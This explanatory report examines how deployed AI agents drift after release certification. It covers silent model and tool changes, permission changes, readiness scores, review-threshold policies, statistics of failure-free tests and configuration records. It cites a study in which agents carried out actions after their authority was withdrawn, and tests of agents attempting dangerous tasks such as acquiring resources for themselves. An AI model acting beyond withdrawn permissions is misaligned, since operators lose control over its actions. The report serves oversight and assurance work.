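# Continuous readiness monitoring of deployed AI agents, compared with certification before release

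## What changes after an AI agent is released

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps by calling tools, which are functions in other software. The model sends a request to a tool, receives the result, and then chooses its next step. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts tools by their effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file, a bank balance or an inbox. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 public tools and estimated their use from downloads. Action tools' share of estimated use rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. These levels are rough because a download does not prove that anyone ran the tool.

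An agent can act only through its tools, so one without an email tool cannot send email, however good its model. Permissions further limit what it can do with those tools. A permission is a right to read certain data or take certain actions, which an organisation usually gives the agent through a credential such as an access token. The agent's effective permissions are everything its tools and credentials actually allow it to do, regardless of what was approved. For example, if a company instructs an agent never to refund more than $50 but the payment system would accept any amount from it, the agent's effective permission is to refund any amount.

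Promotion is the decision to move an agent from testing into production, where it does real work. A release certificate is a recorded judgement, made before promotion, that the agent met stated requirements. The organisation itself or an outside body may issue it. The evidence behind the certificate dates from the day of the tests, but the agent keeps running after that, and other people own much of what it depends on and keep changing it.

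In an invented example, an online shop runs a refund agent with four tools: it can look up an order, search the shop's refund policy, pay back up to $50, and email the customer. The agent handles 2,000 tasks a day. A fault in 1% of tasks would affect 20 tasks a day, and if every task ended in a full $50 refund, the shop would pay out $100,000 a day. Nobody at the shop reads all 2,000 conversations. Before release, the shop tested the agent on a set of past requests, and it did well.

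### Capability and readiness

Those trials measured capability, or what an agent can do in a test. Readiness is whether current evidence supports letting a particular agent do a particular job with the tools and permissions it has been given. Bousetouane (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, arguing that a capable agent may still lack an owner, monitoring or a way to roll it back, and that paperwork cannot make an incapable agent ready. Bousetouane works at ProofAgent.ai and uses the paper to present that project's readiness score, but the distinction does not depend on the score.

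Valid access does not establish that an agent is still ready either. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent that its owners tested under assumptions about how volatile the market is and how easily the agent can buy and sell. A severe market disruption breaks those assumptions. The agent has the same model, strategy, tools and credentials as the day before, and it can still place orders, but the reason for letting it do so unsupervised no longer holds. The example is hypothetical, and Shajari, who signs as an independent researcher, has an email address at a company domain, totaltrust.ai. Still, the example shows that a perfect record of the agent's own parts would not be enough to establish readiness.

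### Who can change a running agent

Five groups can change the refund agent or its circumstances after promotion, four of them without a release by the agent's own team.

| Who makes the change | What may change | Example for the refund agent | Can it reach the agent without a release by its team? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own team | Instructions, settings, choice of model, list of tools | A new instruction about late parcels | No |
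| The model provider | The model, its safety filters, hidden instructions, routing between models | The same model name now leads to a newer version | **Yes**; a fixed version removes only part of the risk |
| A tool's owner | What a tool accepts, returns or does; its description; the data behind it | The refund tool gains an option to pay a different card | **Yes**, where the tool runs on the owner's servers or updates itself |
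| An access administrator | Credentials, roles, limits | The refund limit rises from $50 to $500, or the order-lookup token expires | **Yes** |
| The users | The kind, wording and number of requests | A courier strike brings a flood of claims for lost parcels | **Yes** |

The team's own changes are the easiest to govern, because the team knows about them and can hold back a release until the tests pass. The exception is changes to an agent's persistent memory and learned skills, which Shajari counts among the parts of an agent that can change. An agent that keeps notes from one task to the next may behave differently next month even if nobody has edited anything.

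Most of the trouble with model providers comes from the way teams rent models. A team's software sends text to the provider's address and receives text back, and the provider can change the model behind that address. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software libraries, where updates have version numbers and teams test them before choosing to adopt them. According to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), providers usually change models for safety updates, lower costs or infrastructure work, and they often give no notice.

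A released model can start to fail at a task without losing skill. *Test Before You Deploy* cites a measurement by Chen and colleagues in which the share of GPT-4's code answers that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Either a change in formatting or worse code could cause such a drop, and the result is much the same for a program that uses those answers.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines the public documents and programming interfaces of nine providers to assess how well customers can follow these changes. It distinguishes changes to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, from changes to the system around it: the standing instructions the provider adds to requests, the filters that screen requests, and the rules that route each request to a model. All nine providers offer dated or numbered versions, and five document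 a version that customers can pin, or request by a fixed name. Customers may instead use an alias, a general name that leads to whichever version the provider currently prefers, but only two of the nine providers publish a list showing where each alias leads. DeepSeek, for example, has offered the name deepseek-chat continuously since May 2024 and has moved the model behind it through several versions. One person did the scoring and a co-author audited it. The study covers what providers disclose, so it does not count actual changes.

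*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 model addresses at 10 providers every hour for more than four months, looking for shifts in the probabilities each model gave to its next fragment of text. The study flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 addresses (about 15%), across 7 providers. It had no independent record to check these against, and a shift in probabilities may not make the refund agent's decisions any worse. But such a shift does give the shop reason to doubt that it is still running the model it tested.

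A supplier can also change the software around a model without changing the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes in spring 2026, which affected Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and the Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. On 26 March it introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered the score by 3% on one of the wider tests that the company ran afterwards. Anthropic had reversed or repaired all three changes by 20 April. They did not affect customers who called the models directly through the API, the programming interface.

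The same account shows that a test suite can miss problems that users notice. Neither Anthropic's own use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first, and user reports led the company to them.

Public tools change even faster. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard under which a small program called an MCP server publishes each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the release histories of 515 such servers. By the latest versions, the owners had modified 32.5% of the tools in the earliest versions and withdrawn another 22.1%. The researchers also tried remote servers on a public hosting platform every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. A shop's payment system probably changes less than a public catalogue, so these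 rates are only a rough guide for the refund agent. To measure the effect on agents, the researchers used a language model to simulate such changes on 123 servers and ran twelve models on the old and new versions. The task scores of GPT-5.4 fell by 13.7% and those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 14.4%.

A tool that gains an option may not produce a noticeable error, as a broken tool often does. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, describe a case from Desktop Commander, a server through which an agent can run commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, its command tool accepted only a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also accepts the name of a shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old request still works, so a compatibility test passes. But a rule about safe commands written for one shell no longer determines what may run once the agent can choose another.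 Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight agent clients and security scanners and found none that asks for approval again when a tool starts accepting more inputs, though they could not tell for two of the eight.

Access administrators can reduce or expand an agent's permissions, and either change can cause problems. If the refund agent's access to the policy documents expires, it may go on answering customers without them. If an administrator adds its account to a group with wider rights, the agent can do things that nobody tested. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) changed agents' authority in the middle of a task to test whether they would notice a withdrawn right and stop. In 14 of the changes, the agent could have found out by using the reading tools it already had. Qwen completed the action without authority in 11 of them, Gemma in 13, GPT in 8 and Sonnet in 9; Fable did so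 in 6 of the 11 cases it answered. The numbers are small, but they give no support for relying on agents to check their own permissions.

There is less measurement of how users change. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of more than 250 workshop participants, gathered for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Participants asked what people end up using a system for, how that differs from what the testers expected, and how users change their behaviour as they get used to it. The report does not give a rate at which use drifts. Use of the refund agent could drift if customers learn which wording gets a refund and pass it on, and within weeks the requests could look unlike the ones in the test set.

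### The agent in the legal department

Someone has to notice these changes. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes a case in the legal department of an unnamed major aerospace company. An agent built there by non-engineers began to handle sensitive work, but nobody could say how they would know if it stopped working correctly, or who would get the alert. The company had no way to find out what had changed or which dependency had broken, and nobody knew whose job it was to fix it. The people who built the agent knew their own field well but had no training in keeping software reliable.

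Levy and Berger's one-paragraph account describes a question that went unanswered, and they do not report that the agent failed. They add that the same thing is happening in logistics, procurement, finance and other departments worldwide, but they offer no survey to support this. The story is credible because the mistake is so ordinary. Users see such an agent as something like a spreadsheet, which stays as they left it, but it runs more like a live service that depends on many other services.

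Levy and Berger list nine classes of failure for such agents. Seven are technical: the model, tools, document retrieval, permissions and credentials, output format, the workflow and its schedule, and a decline in the substance of the answers. The other two are governance and ownership, which can lapse when an employee leaves the company even if the agent still passes every technical check.

The aerospace company is not alone in this. Participants in the NIST workshops asked who is responsible for repairing an incident and, if monitoring finds something, "who can act on it?" Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that mature monitoring for agents at the scale of current use does not yet exist. They cite an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. The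 refund agent would complete about 170 tasks in two hours if its work came evenly through the day and night.

An organisation that has released an agent therefore needs to know how to keep its evidence of readiness up to date while the agent works. Levy and Berger's proposal is based on a readiness contract, a list of checkable conditions that must hold for the agent to count as ready. The organisation also needs to know how these checks differ from its existing monitoring. Many engineering teams already record what their software does (observability) and try a new version on a small share of traffic before full release (a canary release), so a manager may reasonably ask why that is not enough.

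The hardest question is how a change of tools or permissions affects an approval the organisation has already given. Better test scores alone cannot answer it. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) points out that evidence of competence shows an agent is likely to use its authority effectively. It does not show that the agent will resist malicious instructions hidden in a customer's message, or that a new tool stays within the old one's limits.

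## What a release certificate shows and what it leaves out

To certify an agent, an organisation needs a set of tests and a rule that turns the results into a decision. Two proposals from 2026 use different rules. The ProofAgent Index combines four scores for the agent and the organisation around it into a single number. READY, from Scale AI, starts from a required success rate and calculates how much of the agent's work people would have to review to reach it. Both include enough figures for a reader to redo the main calculations.

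### The ProofAgent Index

Bousetouane published the index in July 2026 as part of ProofAgent Harness, an open-source program for testing agents. The program scores an agent from 0 to 100 on four dimensions:

- Evaluation covers how the agent behaved in tests, including task success, safety, tool use and resistance to manipulation.
- Context covers the agent's instructions, reference material, memory, tool descriptions and guardrails.
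- Compliance covers whether the agent's behaviour and paperwork satisfy the rules that apply to it. Missing evidence does not count as satisfied.
- Governance covers whether the organisation has an owner for the agent, an approval process, monitoring, a plan for incidents and a way to roll back.

The program combines the scores with a weighted geometric mean. It raises each score to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and raises the product to the power of 1 divided by the sum of the weights. The weights are equal by default, so the result is the fourth root of the product of the four scores. A low score lowers a geometric mean more than an ordinary average. For example, the weakest agent in Bousetouane's test scored 2, 28, 55 and 50, which gives an ordinary average of 33.75 but a geometric mean of 19.81.

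High scores can still make up for a low one when they are combined with a geometric mean. One healthcare agent ran on a weak model with the full set of instructions and controls that Bousetouane labels B5. It scored 52.04 for Evaluation, 92 for Context, 92 for Compliance and 93 for Governance. The geometric mean of these scores is 80.00, only 2.26 points below their ordinary average of 82.26, even though the Evaluation score is about forty points lower than the others.

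The index has hard blocks for defects that no average should outweigh, such as a prohibited use, a critical safety failure, a breach in tool use or missing compliance evidence required by the rules. A hard block caps the final score just below the minimum for release. In Bousetouane's test, that minimum was 65 and the cap was 64. If the refund agent scored 90 on all four dimensions but sent a refund to a stranger's card during a test, its final score would fall from 90 to 64. The program also caps the score while a whole dimension lacks sufficient evidence.

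The final score and the hard blocks place the agent in one of four bands. An agent with a hard block is "blocked", whatever its score. Any other agent is "not ready" below 65, "ready with caveats" from 65 up to 85, and "ready" at 85 or above. The healthcare agent that scored 80.00 was therefore "ready with caveats", and it later failed the exam Bousetouane had set for it.

That exam was part of a test of 12 configurations, which combined two fields (healthcare and finance), three models (weak, middling and strong) and two contexts (B5 and the much poorer B0). Each configuration first went through 25 turns of traps, or requests designed to provoke a failure, and the program calculated the index from those turns. The configuration then went through ten turns with different traps, which decided whether it passed. Four passed and eight failed.

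Bousetouane reports an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.98 for the index. AUC measures how well a score ranks cases. Here, it is the share of pairs of one passing and one failing configuration in which the passing one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Four passes and eight failures make 32 pairs. The index ranked 31 of them correctly and tied on one, which gives 31.5/32, or 0.98. A score that ranked at random would get about 0.5.

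Bousetouane also reports the AUC of simpler scores to show that the full index does better, but the published scores of the 12 configurations do not support that claim.

| Score used for the ranking | AUC as reported | AUC recalculated from the 12 published rows |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation alone | 0.80 | **1.00** |
| Context alone | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Geometric mean of Evaluation and Context | 0.94 | **1.00** |
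| Ordinary average of all four | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Full index without the cap | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Full index with the cap | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Every configuration that passed scored at least 96 on Evaluation, and every one that failed scored at most 52.04, so Evaluation alone separates the two groups perfectly. The cap cannot have improved the ranking, because the six blocked configurations already scored below 64 before it applied (19.81 to 56.78). The tie comes from rounding. To three decimals, the failing healthcare agent scored 80.002 and the lowest passing configuration scored 79.997, so the index ranked that pair in the wrong order and its actual AUC is 0.97. Bousetouane does not explain the discrepancies.

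Governance evidence may still be useful, because the exam was another test of behaviour and so favoured the score that measures behaviour. An agent with no owner and no way to roll back could still get through ten traps, and those gaps would only matter months later. But the test does not support the claim that adding the other three dimensions predicts failures better. Two of the three configurations in the "ready with caveats" band failed.

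There are other reasons for caution. Bousetouane's employer develops both the harness and the index, and Eden AI, which hosted the tested models, provided credits for the work. The same program supplied the traps for both rounds, and its scoring relied mainly on a small language model. If that model misses a type of failure, it probably misses it in both rounds.

A larger run of 10,000 turns on the same 12 configurations is more useful for a team preparing an agent. With the middling model, the share of turns with a defect fell from 49.79% in the poor context to 0.54% in the full one, and with the strong model it fell from 48.98% to 0.84%. The weak model improved too, but it still failed 52.13% of turns. Bousetouane warns against reading these as failure rates in production, since the traps are there to cause failures. The full context changed instructions, tools, guardrails and governance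 together, so a team cannot tell from the result which of them helped.

### How little a clean test proves

A ten-turn exam is very short. If an agent fails 5% of turns, and failing one turn makes failing another neither more nor less likely, it will still complete all ten without a failure about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60).

A similar calculation gives the number of faultless trials needed to support a success rate of 95%. An agent that succeeds at most 95% of the time has a probability of at most 0.95^n of completing n independent trials without a failure. The tester wants this limit to be no more than 5%, so that an agent below the mark would rarely pass every trial. The limit is 5.1% for 58 trials and 4.8% for 59, so the tester needs 59 trials without a failure.

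Here, 95% confidence means that if the true success rate were below 95%, the agent would pass 59 trials in a row less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the agent has a 95% chance of meeting the target. For other target success rates, the number of trials needed is the logarithm of 0.05 divided by the logarithm of the target, rounded up. The last column of the table applies the result to the refund agent's 2,000 tasks a day.

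| Success rate to support, at 95% confidence | Faultless trials needed | Failures a day that the result still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | up to 200 |
| 95% | **59** | up to 100 |
| 99% | 299 | up to 20 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | up to 2 |

*CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing software agents that learn by trial and error, rearranges the formula to give an upper limit on the failure rate. After N trials without a failure, the limit is 1 − δ^(1/N), where δ is the risk of error that the tester accepts. At 90% confidence, about 45 trials without a failure are enough to support a failure rate of at most 5%, which is consistent with the figure of 59 at the stricter 95%. For a ten-turn exam with no failures, the formula gives a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence.

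If a series of trials produces no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses this approximation to calculate that showing a rate of at most one failure in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure. Medicine has long had the same problem. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* makes the same point to surgeons who report no deaths in a series of operations, and refers them to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley on what can be concluded from a count of zero.

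A rule that allows no failures also rejects some good agents. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of passing 59 trials without a failure. The tester can decide beforehand to allow one failure, but then needs 93 trials to support the same 95%. The tester cannot decide this after seeing the results, because second chances make the exam easier to pass. For example, if a team may repeat a failed ten-turn exam once, an agent that fails 5% of turns has an 84% chance of passing without a failure in one of the two attempts.

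All of these numbers depend on the trials being independent and resembling the real work. Ten turns in one conversation are not independent, because a misunderstanding in the second turn may cause an error in the third. If the shop tests its refund agent on 59 wordings of the same complaint about a late parcel, it learns a good deal about how the agent handles late parcels, but almost nothing about how it handles damaged goods.

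### READY and its deployment profile

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a method for taking this uncertainty into account in a release decision, which they call Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, or READY. They work at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services for AI, so they too have an interest in how companies test agents. They observe that organisations rarely need an agent to work unattended, so READY judges the agent together with its reviewers, under an oversight policy that sets when a person steps in.

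In their trial, the agent states how confident it is in each answer. The policy accepts answers at or above a threshold and sends the others to a reviewer. The success rate of the whole arrangement is then

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of answers that the policy accepts, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of the remaining cases that reviewers get right. The procedure has four steps:

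1. The testers run the agent on cases with known answers and divide the cases at random into a development half and a qualification half.
2. On the development half, they look for the threshold that reaches the required success rate with the least human review. They aim five points above the requirement, because a threshold that only just reaches it on one set of cases tends to miss it on the next.
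3. They freeze the policy, so that nobody can adjust it after seeing how it does on the other half.
4. They apply the frozen policy to the qualification half and calculate a lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate of R that allows for the luck of the draw. The policy qualifies only if this bound reaches the requirement. If it does not, the testers need new cases before they can qualify a changed policy.

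The result is a deployment profile that lists the policy, whether it qualified, the success rate and the confidence in that rate, the amount of human review, the cost, and the assumptions behind them all.

Chatrath and colleagues tested READY on 16 systems, using 750 cases from CliniCARE-Bench, a set of clinical audit questions that members of the same team had built. One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They used 375 cases for development and 375 for qualification, required a success rate of 76%, and assumed that reviewers would get 90% of their cases right.

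| System | Right without review (development half) | Cases sent to review | Estimated success with review | Lower bound at 95% confidence | Qualifies at 76%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | **39.2%** | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | **29.6%** | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only if people review everything |

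GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 are almost equally accurate, but the policy would send 147 of the 375 cases to a clinician with GPT-5.4 and only 111 with Sonnet 5. This is because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. By the formula above, about 84% of the answers the policy accepted from Sonnet 5 were right, compared with about 78% for GPT-5.4. A hospital choosing between them could not see this difference from their accuracy scores alone.

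GLM-5.2 was among the most accurate systems, with an estimate above 76%, but it failed because its lower bound was not above 76%. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five levels of confidence across all its answers. On the development half, no threshold met the requirement unless clinicians reviewed every answer, so the system qualified only by leaving the work to them.

Chatrath and colleagues repeated the procedure for 31 requirements and all 16 systems. With the extra five-point margin, 95% of the policies qualified on the second half of the cases, and without it only 46% did. A team that tunes its agent on a test set and reports the score on the same set should likewise expect the agent to do worse on new cases.

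### The conditions on a profile

No clinician reviewed the cases that the policies sent to review. The 90% reviewer accuracy is an assumption, and the comparison between the two models depends on it. If reviewers got every case right, GPT-5.4 would need review for 27.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 for 25.6%, which is nearly the same. If they got 80% right, the figures would be 68.8% and 41.6%.

Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate, for each policy, the lowest reviewer success rate at which it would still qualify. The rate is 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for Sonnet 5. An organisation can test its own reviewers against such a figure, and should use the cases that the agent would actually send them, which are likely to be harder than average. Chatrath and colleagues also cite a review of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two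 alone.

The results also depend on how success is defined. The main results count a case as a success if the verdict is right, however the agent reached it. In 21.9% of the 12,000 runs, the agent made a disqualifying procedural mistake. When Chatrath and colleagues count these runs as failures, the share of cases for review rises to 46.9% for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Sonnet 5, and from about 38% to 100% for two other Gemini systems. They write that GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 both become undeployable under this definition, but their table shows both qualifying. A shop has the same choice when deciding whether to count a refund as correct if the amount is right but the agent never checked the order.

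A profile holds only for the configuration and type of cases tested. Under READY, an organisation that changes an assumption, such as the required success rate or the cost of a reviewer, can recalculate the profile from the old records. If it changes how it scores answers, it can rescore the saved runs, provided they contain everything the new scoring needs. If the agent, its tools, its environment or the mix of cases changes materially, the organisation has to run the tests again.

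Setting a stricter target for the refund agent's correct refunds would require only a new calculation. A new option in the payment tool or a new model behind the same name would require new tests, but the shop may not notice either change. Chatrath and colleagues say monitoring after release is important for deciding when to requalify, but its design is outside the scope of their work.

### The case for and against relying on certification

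An agent can fail a test before release without hurting anyone. A shop, for example, can have a tester pose as a fraudster against a copy of its payment system. If the agent pays the tester, the shop loses no money, whereas monitoring might reveal the same weakness only after a real fraudster had exploited it. The shop can also decide not to release the agent, so that no customer uses it. After release, some harm has usually happened by the time the shop stops the agent, even if it acts quickly.

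Testers can also choose which cases to try. If one refund request in a thousand were an attempt at fraud, the live agent would see two a day, and the shop would wait about 150 days for the 299 cases that could support a claim of a 99% success rate against fraud. A tester can write that many in advance, though they will resemble real fraud only as far as the tester can imagine it.

Test cases also come with known answers. The clinical trial had a reference verdict for every case, but Chatrath and colleagues point out that nobody generally knows whether an answer is right when the policy has to accept it. The shop has 2,000 new tasks a day to learn from, but somebody must first work out which refunds were mistakes.

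The advantage of safe testing is greatest for dangerous tasks, where people are also most tempted to read too much into a clean result. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several steps, such as acquiring resources for itself. Agents rarely complete the whole task, so testers start the agent at each step in turn and try it there a few times. A clean sheet is a record in which the agent never succeeded at any step.

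How much reassurance a clean certificate gives depends on what happens after a failed attempt in the real world. An agent that has to start over after every failure must complete all the steps in one run, while an agent that keeps its progress can work on one step at a time. Let p be a small chance of success at each of k steps, and B the number of attempts. For large B and rare success, the chance of finishing is roughly B × p^k if the agent starts over and (B × p)^k / k! if it keeps its progress, which is much larger.

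Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues work through an example with four steps and ten failed attempts at each. They use this record to support the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports the claim for up to 169 attempts, or 185 with a more exact computer calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports the claim for only ten. A certificate that reported only "no successes in 40 attempts" would leave out whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure, so readers couldn't tell which limit applies.

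Both results also assume that the agent's chance of success at a step in real use is never higher than in the test, whatever has happened before. The test does not check this. It is not enough for the assumption to hold on average, because successes may occur together. Suppose one customer in ten has found a wording that always gets past the refund agent's two checks. Each check then misses 10% of customers. If the misses were independent, 1% of customers would get past both checks, but 10% do because the same customers get past each one.

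Ordinary test results also depend on the mix of tasks, which may be different in real use. In the clinical trial, the systems were right in 85.6% of the cases where they answered yes, but in only 33.6% of those they called medically ambiguous. A hospital with more ambiguous patients would probably see lower accuracy from the same system. Suppose the refund agent handles 98% of ordinary requests correctly but only 70% of claims for lost parcels. If one request in ten is for a lost parcel, it succeeds 95.2% of the time. If a courier strike raises that share to half, its success rate drops to 84%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

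Rare faults in everyday work are also easier to find after release. To support the claim that the agent fails at most once in 2,000 tasks, the shop would need about 6,000 tests without a failure. Few teams write that many, but the live agent completes 6,000 tasks in three days. If the shop uses those tasks as evidence, it has to accept any failures that occur in them, and somebody still has to check the outcomes.

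A failed test deserves more weight than a passed one. If the refund agent pays a stranger's card once in a realistic test, the shop knows that this can happen and has good grounds to hold the agent back. If the agent passes 59 such tests, it may still make that payment in up to one such case in twenty. It makes sense to block a release after a failed test and, after a clean result, to allow only as much unsupervised work as the number and variety of the tests can support. A $50 limit enforced by the payment system does more to contain the remaining risk than passing ten more tests.

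Even a large and varied set of tests provides no evidence about a model version or tool option that appeared after testing. The certificate remains useful after such a change only if the shop kept a record of exactly what it tested, so that it can tell which tests still apply.

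## Recording exactly what was certified

Suppose the refund agent starts turning down claims it used to pay. To find out what has changed since the tests, the shop has to compare the running agent with a description of the one it tested. That description, called the certified configuration, lists the exact code, model version, instructions, tools, data sources, permissions and settings that the certificate covers. If nobody wrote it down at the time, the shop probably can't reconstruct it months later, because the model provider and the tools' owners may have replaced their parts.

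Software engineers call this work configuration management. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessada-Vial, 2026) describes it as identifying the parts of a system, controlling changes to them, recording their current state, and checking the system against the record. The approved set of versions is called a baseline, and nobody may edit it after approval. Quessada-Vial, who works at the consultancy PwC and proposes a new model for these records, compared five platforms that teams use to monitor language-model applications. All five keep versions of prompts, but by Quessada-Vial's reading none has a built-in baseline for a whole agent.

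Test results need to identify what the team tested. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) describes a release pipeline, the automated steps that take software from development to production, that passed an AI system based on fourteen evidence records, all with an empty identity field. The only identifier left was the name of the slot in which the software ran, which two different releases shared. The pipeline's own checks missed the fault. An outside tool found it, and the team fixed it within a week.

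### Digests and version labels

People can reassign a version label, such as "refund-agent-7", to something else. A content digest is a short code that a program calculates from the content itself. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing $50 to $500 in the agent's instructions gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 digest.

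Developers sometimes change labels that others expect to stay fixed. Zacchiroli (2026), in *Mutating the "Immutable"*, studied tags in Git, the program most software teams use to store their code. A tag marks a particular release, and developers tend to treat it as permanent. Zacchiroli found 10.2 million altered tags in 189,000 of 328.4 million public code repositories. That is fewer than one repository in 1,700, but 32 packages in Nixpkgs, a large public collection of software packages, relied on altered tags, and seven of those packages had confirmed build errors. Zacchiroli advises teams to refer to code by its digest instead.

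Model labels have a similar weakness. Azarang cites a 2024 study of Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, in which 40.87% of changes to model weights appeared in neither the model's name nor its documentation.

A digest shows that two files differ, but not how, and an extra space changes it as much as a new refund limit does. The shop should therefore keep the text with the digest, so that someone can read the difference and judge whether it matters.

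### The record for the refund agent

Azarang lists seven things that determine how an agent behaves: its source code, model version, instructions, document retrieval, tool definitions, runtime settings and environment. The list leaves out the agent's permissions, which the shop has to add. For the refund agent, the record could look like this:

| Field | What the shop records | How it identifies the field | If the field differs at release |
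|---|---|---|---|
| Code and libraries | The built package and the exact libraries | Digest | Stop |
| Instructions | The full text | Digest | Stop |
| Model | Provider, dated version, region and settings, with sample answers from the day of the tests | **Provider's label**, plus the samples | Stop |
| Four tools | Each tool's name, description, inputs and outputs | Digest of the definition, **owner's label** for the service behind it | Stop |
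| Refund policy | The documents and the search settings | Digest | Stop |
| Permissions | The account's roles and the $50 limit, read from the payment system | Copy of the settings | Stop |
| Guardrails | The rules that block a refund or pass it to a person | Digest | Stop |
| Environment | Test or production, server addresses, where the logs go | Label | Report it and continue |
| Evidence | Test cases, results and date | Digest of the configuration tested | Stop |
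| Approval | Who approved what work, and when | The same digest | Stop |

The shop can get one digest for the whole configuration by listing, in a fixed order, the fields that must match and calculating the digest of that list. The test results and the approval then both refer to this digest. But the list identifies the model and the services behind the tools only by label, so the digest stays the same if the provider changes the model behind its label.

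Some fields have to differ. The tests ran against a copy of the payment system, and the released agent uses the real one, so a digest of everything would fail to match at every release, and people would soon ignore the mismatches. Azarang proposes deciding in advance which fields must match and which may differ. Code, libraries, instructions, tool interfaces, the model and its location, and the guardrail policy must match, and any difference blocks the release. The environment's name and the settings meant to vary between environments may differ, and the check only reports those differences. The configuration file's digest may also differ, because the file usually mixes both kinds of setting, so the check compares the important settings inside it one by one.

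Deciding where a field belongs takes some judgement. The address of the payment system can differ between test and production, but the refund limit must be the same in both. If the shop files the limit under "environment settings", the check will accept a limit of $500 even if a different limit was certified.

Azarang expects an ordinary digest of the source code to work as well as a more elaborate record when a team keeps the model fixed, stores the prompts with the code, retrieves no documents while the agent runs, and uses tools that don't change. The refund agent doesn't meet these conditions because it rents its model and calls other people's services.

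### Four kinds of continuity

A complete record still has to connect the tests to the release. Azarang sets four conditions for a justified promotion, and a release can meet some but not others.

- Artifact continuity means that the package the shop tested is the package it deploys. It breaks if a server rebuilds the agent after the tests and picks up a newer library.
- Behavioural continuity means that everything that determines the agent's behaviour is the same as in the tests. It breaks if the same package now calls a newer model.
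- Evidence continuity means that the test results came from this configuration and not from an earlier one. It breaks if the shop rewrites the instructions on Tuesday and attaches Monday's results to the request for approval.
- Authority continuity means that a person entitled to decide approved this deployment, for this work, after seeing the evidence. It breaks if a manager approves refunds of up to $50 and the shop deploys the agent with a limit of $500.

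A program can check most of this by comparing records. It can't tell whether the manager read the results before approving, as Azarang acknowledges.

Azarang also grades how firmly a release process ties its evidence to what it releases, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Depth | What the process requires before release | The refund agent at this depth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Any developer can put a new version live |
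| 1 | Approval by an entitled person, with no evidence | A manager clicks "approve" |
| 2 | A passed automated test, with no link to an exact version | "The refund agent" passed, but nobody can tell which one |
| 3 | A passed test whose result carries the digest of what the team tested | The results belong to one exact configuration |
| 4 | The same, with an approval that refers to that digest | The manager approved that exact configuration |

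A test and an approval guard against different mistakes, so depth 2 is not necessarily safer than depth 1. A process that has both still counts as depth 2 if neither is tied to a digest. The move from depth 2 to depth 3 is the large step, because it lets people show that a result applies to the version in use.

Processes do not always reach the depth their designers intended. Azarang examined 30 public software projects on GitHub. He chose 15 of them because they had adopted tools that tie a release to a digest, and all 15 had set up their pipelines for depth 3. Their published evidence showed that five had reached it and two had fallen short. He could not grade the other eight, mostly because their release pages held only source code, not the built packages. These were ordinary software releases, so the study doesn't measure how well anyone ties evidence to a whole agent configuration.

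### What platforms record by default

To find out whether platforms keep this record automatically, Azarang read the documentation of 47 of them. Twenty build and release software, and 27 serve models or run agents. He graded each platform on four kinds of record, and all 188 grades were then redone without sight of the first ones. A record counted as "default" if the platform makes it whenever a customer uses the ordinary mechanism, without switching on a separate feature.

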